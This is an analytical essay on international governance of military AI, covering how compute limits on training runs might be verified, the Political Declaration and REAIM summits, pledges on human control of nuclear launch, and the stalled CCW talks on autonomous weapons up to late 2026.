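States have a lot of experience with verification, but most of it concerns nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than fifty years. It finds only two major ones in other areas of arms control since the Second World War, covering chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe. Nuclear inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured nuclear material. Large AI training runs have more in common with these than the software inside weapons does, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

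Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report them. Assume that a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, does useful work 40% of the time, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
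| 10²⁶ operations in a year | About 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations in a year, with a method ten times as efficient | About 800 | 1 megawatt |

The first run would be hard to hide from a government that tracked chip sales and watched for new power lines. The third could fit inside an ordinary data centre, and the treaty would allow it even though it produced an equally capable model. Better methods therefore make a limit on computation both harder to verify and less meaningful.

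Satellites and electricity bills also cannot show what a data centre is doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or run a model that answers customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell these uses apart in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the recorded training produced the snapshots. Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the chips used about 95% of the time. But sampling cannot catch a run on chips that the country never registered, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory.

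*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually verify rules on AI development and deployment that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six methods, which rely on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Because the methods are largely independent, a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested, and the paper does not claim that the methods would work for small models.

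Checks on weapons software are much less promising. Scharre and Lamberth note that a state could let inspectors examine a permitted program, then install a forbidden one after they left. It could change thousands of weapons this way far faster than it could build new missiles. Continuous monitoring might catch the change, but it might also show a rival how to defeat the weapon. Britain and Norway faced a similar secrecy problem when they practised verifying the dismantlement of a mock nuclear weapon without revealing its design. Their exercise suggests that secrecy need not rule out inspection, but the comparison is limited because a warhead can't be altered by a software update after inspectors leave.

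States could instead restrict something visible. Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones rather than only the autonomous ones, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried. This would be much easier to check, but armies would lose the remotely piloted drones that many of them now depend on. States could also regulate behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to other ships. That works where other states can watch the behaviour, but they could not watch a computer advising a general in a nuclear command post.

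### Four candidate norms

No formula combines the six conditions, so an overall rating is a judgement about which ones matter most.

| Condition | A human decides on nuclear launch | A human controls each attack | States share testing practices and incident warnings | States limit the scale or automation of frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived horror | High: an error could start a nuclear war | Medium: many people object, but the wounds are the same | Low: silence looks careless, not cruel | Disputed: experts disagree about the danger |
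| Military value given up | Usually low | High, especially when jamming separates drones from their pilots | Low, though a warning may reveal a weakness | Potentially very high |
| Clarity | Fair, if states define "decide" | Poor: "control" may mean choosing a target or only being able to stop an attack | Fair for incidents, poor for testing | Good for scale, poor for automation |
| Visibility of violations | Very low | Low | Low: other states cannot see a warning that nobody sent | Fair for large training runs, low for automation |
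| Capable actors | Nine states | Dozens of states, and armed groups | Two states can start | Few, while advanced chips remain scarce |
| Support from leading powers | Pledges from some | Divided | Easiest to obtain | Weak |
| **Likely to hold?** | **Yes in peacetime, less surely in a crisis** | **Not as a general rule** | **Yes, with modest effects** | **Not at present** |

The norm of keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch rates well even though violations would be very hard to detect, because it mostly does not depend on reciprocity. A government that fears a false alarm in its own computers has reason to follow the norm whatever its rivals do. That reason is weakest for a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system for that situation, though former officers say it left the final decision to a crew in a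 bunker.

A norm requiring human control of each attack has the opposite problem, because the military value of attacking without it keeps rising and rivals cannot confirm one another's restraint. Maas also doubts that the norm would achieve its purpose. He thinks many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that occur when the parts of a complex, fast-moving system interact in ways nobody foresaw. An operator could approve every attack and still not understand what the system was about to do. Maas concludes that assurances of human control are "largely inadequate". This is a good reason not to rely on human control alone, but an operator who can cancel an attack will still prevent some mistakes.

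Sharing incident warnings requires little sacrifice, and both sides gain if a warning prevents a crisis. These features also limit what sharing can achieve, because a state can report harmless incidents, withhold embarrassing ones and still appear cooperative. States could reduce this problem by agreeing on a short list of events they must report, such as an autonomous vessel crossing a border by mistake. The other side would often see such events for itself, so it would notice if a state failed to report them.

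A limit on the scale of frontier AI is the easiest of the four to verify but the hardest to accept, because a government that expects a lasting lead from a larger model has little reason to agree to it. The table follows Scharre and Lamberth in putting military value first. If visibility matters most, as the theory of reciprocity suggests, this limit should have a better rating than the table gives it. A limit on automation, or how much of the work of building new AI systems other AI systems may do, would be even harder to establish. Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would need a company's internal records to learn whether people or AI systems had designed its latest experiments.

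### Is AI too general for any norm?

Sceptics compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Scharre and Lamberth, who do not share the sceptics' conclusion, concede that a promise of "no AI" would be like a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Much of the military benefit will probably come from uses that nobody would want to ban, such as predicting when an engine will fail or sorting satellite images. Together, these uses let an army find and attack targets faster than its enemy can, but each is harmless alone, so no single step crosses a line at which other states could object.

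The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons strengthens the sceptics' case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report criticism that the American definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes most weapons that armies have or will soon have. A sceptic can argue that better drafting cannot solve this, because states will reject any definition wide enough to matter, since it would cover weapons they refuse to give up.

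But states have restricted particular products of a general technology before, as when they prohibited poison gas without having to define chemistry. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chlorine, despite its many civilian uses, because it prohibits toxic chemicals according to their purpose and exempts peaceful uses. Scharre and Lamberth add that the limits on submarines and bombers failed because of how the weapons worked in war, not because states couldn't define them.

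Norms can also govern an act or its effects without mentioning AI. The rule against attacking medics applies whether a soldier or a computer picks the target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose deciding which systems need special oversight by looking at both the technology and its use. A system would qualify if it cannot function without machine learning, poses risks specific to machine learning, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. This definition avoids the argument over the word "autonomous", but it would cover so much modern targeting software that it is better suited to triggering stricter tests than to defining a ban.

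The reply refutes the claim that AI is too general for any norm. It is strongest for nuclear launch, where the act is specific and the effect is unmistakable, and weakest for frontier AI, where the danger comes partly from the generality itself. A model that can help with medical research, write software and plan a cyber attack has no single purpose that a rule could target. Governments can regulate particular uses of it, but a limit on building it has to rely on a proxy such as training computation, and the table of training runs shows how quickly that proxy could stop being useful.

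## What have states accepted about military AI without a treaty?

Dozens of states have said they will keep their military AI within existing international law, test it, train the people who use it and hold humans responsible for what it does. Five of the nine nuclear powers have also said in some form that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. All these commitments are voluntary and nobody verifies them. The United States promoted several of them but has largely stopped doing so since 2025.

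### What the texts ask of states

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. It covers all military AI, including software that sorts intelligence or runs a payroll. Most of its ten measures begin "States should ensure". Senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications". Operators should learn a system's limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Each system should have well-defined uses and be tested throughout its life, and crews should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

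The declaration's ten measures use the weak verb "should", but it also lists six things that endorsing states "will" do, starting with "implement these measures". An endorsing state therefore promises to carry out all ten. The measures' imprecision is a larger weakness. Six of them contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government judges for itself what is appropriate. Systems should be open to audit, but only by the state's own defence personnel.

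The Netherlands began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) at The Hague in February 2023. Governments, companies and researchers attend. The Hague "Call to Action" mostly described benefits and risks, and invited governments to write national strategies. The "Blueprint for Action", from the Seoul summit in September 2024, had twenty points on international security, responsible use and future governance. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* called the blueprint "light on how to operationalize the various actions".

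The "Pathways to Action", from A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, was meant to fix that, and parts of it are concrete. It invites states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, record incidents and name an official to coordinate the work. It also says that software that advises commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that states should anticipate advances, possibly including superintelligence, that outpace their testing methods. But all 21 requests are only invitations, qualified by "as applicable". Some are weaker still. The request on crisis hotlines, for example, is only for "considering" them, so a government could meet it by considering a hotline and deciding against it.

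The UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI mostly call for discussion and reporting, and demand little of armed forces. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the 2024 text encouraged states to address the risks and called on them to share knowledge with developing countries voluntarily. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views about military AI other than autonomous weapons. In August 2025 he recommended a dedicated process on military AI. The Assembly instead agreed to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which might prepare the way for a formal working group, according to Just Security.

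That has since become less likely. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the CCW talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 produced only a promise of further discussion. States that want a treaty on those weapons may now pursue one in the Assembly, and Just Security doubted that governments would agree to run two formal processes there at once.

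| Text | What it asks | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | States "should ensure" oversight, training and testing; endorsers "will" implement this | 54 states by March 2024 | Founder, inactive since 2025 | Did not endorse |
| The Hague, 2023 | Write national strategies | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Twenty actions, including human involvement in nuclear decisions | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
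| A Coruña, 2026 | An invitation to review, test, document and share information | 45 states by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly text, 2024 | Cooperate voluntarily; report on states' views | 165 to 2 in committee, 6 abstentions | In favour | Not opposed |
| General Assembly text, 2025 | Meet for informal exchanges | 167 to 5, 5 abstentions | Against | Not opposed |

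### The Political Declaration since 2025

Support for the Political Declaration grew quickly at first. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. Later that month, Vergun (2023) reported 47 in the US Defense Department's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. By March 2024, when the State Department hosted a meeting of 60 countries, 54 states had endorsed the declaration. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the plan was for three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

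This work stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn also describe the declaration's training and assistance for other countries as a thing of the past, and suggest that REAIM take them over. The declaration has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so it can lapse in practice without anyone cancelling it. Endorsing states said they would "pursue continued discussions" with one another, but the government that used to convene those discussions no longer does.

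American policy has also moved away from the declaration's language. Just Security notes that the military's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The strategy's main limit on AI is that its use must be lawful.

Many of the ten measures could survive this change as ordinary engineering practice, because armies have their own reasons to want weapons that work and crews that understand them. But the declaration works as a norm only if other states can cite it and expect a response, and Washington has become less willing to respond. In 2025 it told the UN that the resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime". PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October 2026 Washington said the UN was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military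 domain. Both statements object to the forum without disputing that armies should test their systems or train their operators.

### Fewer signatures at A Coruña

Only 35 of the 85 states attending the A Coruña summit had endorsed its text by the time it ended, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsing states three weeks later, and a list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 by July. The July total was still at least a quarter below Seoul's.

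Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington are reluctant to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS thinks the summit's delay from 2025 to 2026 also reduced momentum.

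The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma". That description fits only the parts of the A Coruña text that would slow deployment or reveal information to an enemy. A state that tests its targeting software benefits even if its rivals don't test theirs, because testing prevents failures in its own systems.

Support did not fall at the UN, which suggests that governments have not generally turned against the standards themselves. The resolution on military AI won 165 votes in committee in 2024. A year later its successor won 166, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and then 167 in the full Assembly. The number of opponents rose from two to five, and the new opponents included the United States and Israel. These votes are not strong evidence, because voting for a three-day meeting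 is easier than promising to keep audit trails.

Some governments probably did not sign the A Coruña text because they were tired of declarations, since it was the third in three years. But fatigue should affect governments roughly at random, and the absences seem to follow a pattern. Five EU members were missing from Spain's list in July: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia, depend heavily on American protection and had recently left the landmine treaty. They may have been wary of offending Washington or of accepting any new limit on their weapons. But Finland, which also left the landmine treaty, endorsed the A Coruña text.

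A lower count can also mean that a text demands more, as Downs and his co-authors' argument about the depth of treaties would suggest. The A Coruña text asks for more detailed measures than its predecessors. However, it leaves out the Seoul clause on nuclear weapons, which did not bring China back. RSIS points out that it also omits three of the five main recommendations of an expert commission set up by the Dutch government. One of the three was a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use.

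Most governments therefore still seem to accept the standards, but fewer are willing to promote them without American support, which is a serious loss for a norm at this stage. Finnemore and Sikkink's rough minimum for a cascade is one-third of UN members, or about 64 states. REAIM came close to that number in 2024 but has since fallen further below it, and it has lost both of the states that lead in developing AI. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik. RSIS would prefer future summits to work on implementation instead of producing another document, in which case signatures would no longer be the right measure.

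### Human control over nuclear launch

The most specific norm on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain had said separately that year that humans would keep political control of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI. The US Congress adopted a related policy statement in the defence authorisation act of December 2024, which gives the principle some support in American law that does not depend on the president.

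The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration included the three governments' wording, but the final version that November did not. The Seoul text later included a similar clause, which Just Security identifies as the main reason China refused to endorse that document.

Two months after Seoul, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not previously agreed to such a statement with the United States. It may have accepted the Lima statement because it covers only the decision itself, while the Seoul clause also covered the actions that inform the decision, which could include analyzing warning data. China may also have found it easier to agree with the United States as an equal than to adopt language that three rival nuclear powers had written. The understanding was not a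 treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

Russia has not publicly joined these pledges. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, says that the president decides on nuclear use, but that rule does not settle what software may do. The Soviet-built Perimeter system is a reason to want a clearer answer.

In 2025 Mexico brought a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons to the UN General Assembly. It "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

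| State | What it has said | Vote in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Humans will control actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Against |
| China | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Russia | The president takes the decision; no comparable pledge on AI | Against |

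Pakistan also abstained, while Israel and North Korea voted against.

Three governments voted against a principle they had already announced, possibly because of the resolution's scope or its wording. The resolution covers entire command systems, whereas the three governments promised human control only over "critical" actions and can decide for themselves which actions are critical. It also makes demands about nuclear arsenals, which nuclear powers rarely accept from the Assembly, especially in a text that looks forward to abolishing those arsenals. A government could object on either ground and still believe in the norm. Both objections also show that these governments want to define the norm themselves, which makes it harder for anyone else to hold them to it.

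Other states have continued to press for human control of nuclear weapons. On 19 October 2026, India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In early December, 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

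There is fairly good evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, which relies on what officials say. Governments that disagree about almost everything else in nuclear policy have affirmed the same principle, and none of them openly claims a right to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. But few leaders would want to hand their most important power to a machine anyway, so the pledges show what governments consider acceptable, but not that the norm has stopped any of them from doing something they wanted to do.

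### What the nuclear pledges leave open

A person can make the final decision and still depend almost entirely on software. AI could interpret satellite images, estimate whether an attack is under way, rank the possible responses and draft the orders. The narrower pledges by China and India cover none of these steps. The American, British and French wording covers more because it mentions "informing" a decision, but the human "involvement" it calls for might mean only that an officer reads out a computer's conclusion.

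Early warning is the most worrying gap. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would hardly begin with so few missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. If he had believed the satellites and passed the warning on, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision themselves, so they would have met the terms of today's pledges while acting on a mistake.

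A simple calculation shows how much depends on the second source of information. Suppose that a real attack occurs on one day in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴), or about 1%.

Suppose a second system, equally accurate and fully independent, must also raise an alarm. Both systems would give false alarms on the same day once in 100 million days, so the probability that a joint alarm is real rises to about 99%.

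The United States has long tried to confirm an attack with two different kinds of sensor, usually heat-detecting satellites and ground radars. If one AI model combined both streams of data, a single flaw in the model could produce the same error in both. In the worst case, the two would always fail together, and a joint alarm would be no more reliable than an alarm from one system, at about 1%. The officer in charge would see two sources agreeing and might reasonably be almost certain that an attack was under way. The numbers are only illustrative, because the real figures are secret and actual sensors are never fully independent.

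More specific pledges could reduce this danger. Governments could promise to process each kind of sensor data with separate software, to let officers see the raw data behind a warning, or not to raise their forces' alert level because of a warning based on AI alone. Other states could not easily verify such promises, but the promises would give a government's own officers far clearer instructions than "human control" does.

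## Why is there still no binding rule on autonomous weapons?

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, and most now say they want a treaty. But the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 parties can block a decision, and the United States and Russia oppose binding limits. Even supporters of a treaty disagree about what prohibitions it should add to the laws of war. In November 2026 the parties gave their experts two more years to write an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

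### From guiding principles to a rolling text

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, urged states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. That month a group of organisations launched the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots. Some of its founders, including Human Rights Watch, had also campaigned against landmines. Parties to the CCW held their first meeting on the subject in May 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, began work in 2017.

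In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that states should review the legality of new weapons, and that humans stay responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They also warn against hampering peaceful uses of the technology. Russia and the United States could accept the principles easily because they do not prohibit any weapon or specify how much human involvement an attack needs.

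The group produced little over the next few years. Its 2022 report, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* calls relatively brief, mainly restated that states are responsible for their own wrongful acts. In November 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned states' proposals into a draft known as the rolling text and revised it over thirty days of formal meetings. One passage in the December 2025 version (CCW GGE on LAWS, *Rolling Text*, 2025) says states should train people in what the weapon can and cannot do and give operators control screens they can understand.

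### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Most treaty proposals now take a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and permits the others under conditions. The conditions might limit where a weapon can operate, for how long and against what kinds of target. The two-tier approach makes a treaty easier to accept, because navies could keep the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

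States disagree about which weapons to prohibit. A cautious rule would prohibit only weapons that an army could never use lawfully, such as those that nobody can direct at a specific military target. This would add little, because the laws of war already forbid such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radar stations. That would exclude objects that become targets only because of how the enemy uses them, such as a school with soldiers inside.

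Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol a street and attack anyone carrying a rifle. The cautious version would allow this if the drone can distinguish fighters from armed police and recognise people who are surrendering. The ICRC's version would prohibit it however good the software is. As software improves, the cautious version will therefore prohibit fewer weapons, while the ICRC's ban on targeting people will cover the same ones. Both versions would allow a drone to spend half an hour looking for tanks in an empty desert.

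### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The draft considered at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, contained several prohibitions, which the ICRC urged states to keep. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep a paragraph on human control and judgement that called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". On the final day, Reuters reported that the United States and Russia might prevent an agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group adopted a report by consensus, but a week later Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and removed important paragraphs, according to an unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

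The most detailed press account of the result is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator stepping in. The definition excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. States should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the area and duration of their use, and be able to stop them where feasible.

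France told the September meeting that the report contained clear prohibitions and confirmed the two-tier approach. The ICRC said the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition and had only restated general principles. Both can be right because the report forbids what the law already forbids, as the cautious version would. The definition is a more substantial achievement. Disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon had been one of the best arguments against regulating them, and the United States praised the definition as clear and flexible.

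### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties had three main proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. (A protocol is a separate treaty attached to the CCW that binds only the states that join it.) Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, suggested 15 days a year and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States wanted an explicitly non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029.

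The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to speeches by observers such as the European Union, and on the first day Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold's second article, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), traces how the mandate changed over the following days.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
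| 23 October | Negotiate a draft "protocol" |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
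| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. The meetings were also closed, so outsiders cannot confirm every step. Other accounts support the main point. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the Guardian also attributed the failure to Russian objections. The final document confirms that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but it does not name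 the objecting states.

Løvold's verdict is less reliable than his chronology. He writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, but Washington had asked for a text that was certain not to be binding. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates had looked for a compromise. Løvold also describes the planned instrument as having "no clear content", but according to the final document, it is to set out the principles and requirements of the laws of war that apply to these weapons, and how states should carry them out. The experts must also consider whether the law needs developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

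The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the Guardian said the talks had collapsed. Both views have some merit. The 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, and the new one covers the instrument itself, with a report due in 2028. But diplomats gave up the words "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The last two losses matter more, because a group told to elaborate a protocol would be writing a treaty, whereas a group told to negotiate an instrument could still end up with a declaration.

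### One objection is enough

The experts must also adopt their 2028 report by consensus, so any party can stop them from recommending a protocol. This veto rests on long practice. The United Nations records a statement, prepared for the CCW's 2001 review conference, that the parties had always worked by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". Even if each of the 128 parties had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the proposal would have only about a 28% chance of passing.

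Defenders of the consensus rule say that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations and ensures that they have accepted any agreement that results. The CCW did produce a protocol on blinding lasers this way in 1995. But its members failed to agree on anti-vehicle mines in 2006, after five years of work, and on cluster munitions in 2011. Its only new protocol since the 1990s, adopted in 2003, deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. States seem to reach consensus in the CCW when a proposed agreement requires little of the powers that could veto it.

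### The arguments for and against a treaty

Supporters of a binding rule argue that existing law is hard to apply to these weapons. An army must judge whether an attack would harm civilians excessively compared with its military advantage. Somebody can judge this for a specific building when a pilot attacks it, but the operator of an autonomous weapon may have to judge before knowing what the weapon will strike, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Supporters also fear that armed groups and criminals will obtain the weapons. Austria adds that without a common rule, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

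The **United States** answers that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, for example by letting a missile call off its attack when it detects a bus. Its paper also argues that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. This is a reasonable case for soft law in general, but it is less persuasive from a government that stopped promoting its own declaration on military AI in 2025. The benefit to civilians is also a reason to regulate the weapons well, which a two-tier treaty could do.

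**Russia** also thinks existing law is sufficient, and sees no convincing argument for restricting the weapons in advance. It accepts that humans must control them, but says each state should decide how, which would make it hard for another state to show that Russia had broken a rule requiring human control. Russia insists that the CCW is the right place for the discussion and that moving it elsewhere would be counterproductive. This position serves Russia's interests because it has a veto in the CCW.

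**Israel** argues, much as the United States does, that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. It joined the United States and Russia in opposing a quick move to binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

**India** worries more about fairness and access to technology. In September it said that states "inhabit different security realities", and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. It wants the experts to have enough time and opposes any parallel rules outside the CCW. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals, so it would give up more than it gained from a treaty that they could ignore.

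**China** has taken a different position from the other military powers. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It later proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, much like the two-tier approach. But a weapon counts as unacceptable only if it meets several conditions, including that nobody can switch it off once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban while giving up almost nothing, and let the United States and Russia take the blame for blocking one. Still, the Guardian counted China and Iran among the states that backed a new protocol or were open to one in November, so a narrow ban might be within reach if the United States and Russia changed their minds.

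The positions of several American allies are less clear. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of a new binding law, but also said that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were willing to consider one. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. These governments are probably willing to negotiate without committing to a binding result.

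### The votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table shows the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The full Assembly votes afterwards, usually with similar results.

| Year | Yes | No | Abstained | States voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
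| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States changed its position the most, voting yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025 and 2026. Israel abstained in 2023 but has since started voting no. India voted no in 2023 but has not done so since, perhaps because later resolutions have directed states back to the CCW rather than towards a separate process. China abstained in 2023 and 2026.

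Support for the resolutions stayed roughly level as they asked for more. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2025 text called on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and the 2026 text called on them to move to negotiations. Governments are evidently comfortable with the idea of a treaty, but none of these resolutions required a state to change anything about its own weapons.

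Fewer states express support as the question becomes more specific. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives its count halfway through the November conference. Reuters put the number at around 100, so the campaign does not seem to have inflated it. By September, only 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and they said so before the text was weakened for the last time. Support is also weaker among the governments most involved in the talks. Of the 26 states that spoke most in the experts' meetings in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had declared no position.

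### What a majority can do without the military powers

The 130 states that support a treaty make up about two-thirds of UN members, twice the share that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as a rough minimum for a norm cascade. No cascade has followed, partly because there is no treaty to join, and speaking in favour of one is not the same as adopting it. The majority also cannot create customary law that binds the main opponents, because the United States and Russia have objected from the start and would probably count as persistent objectors.

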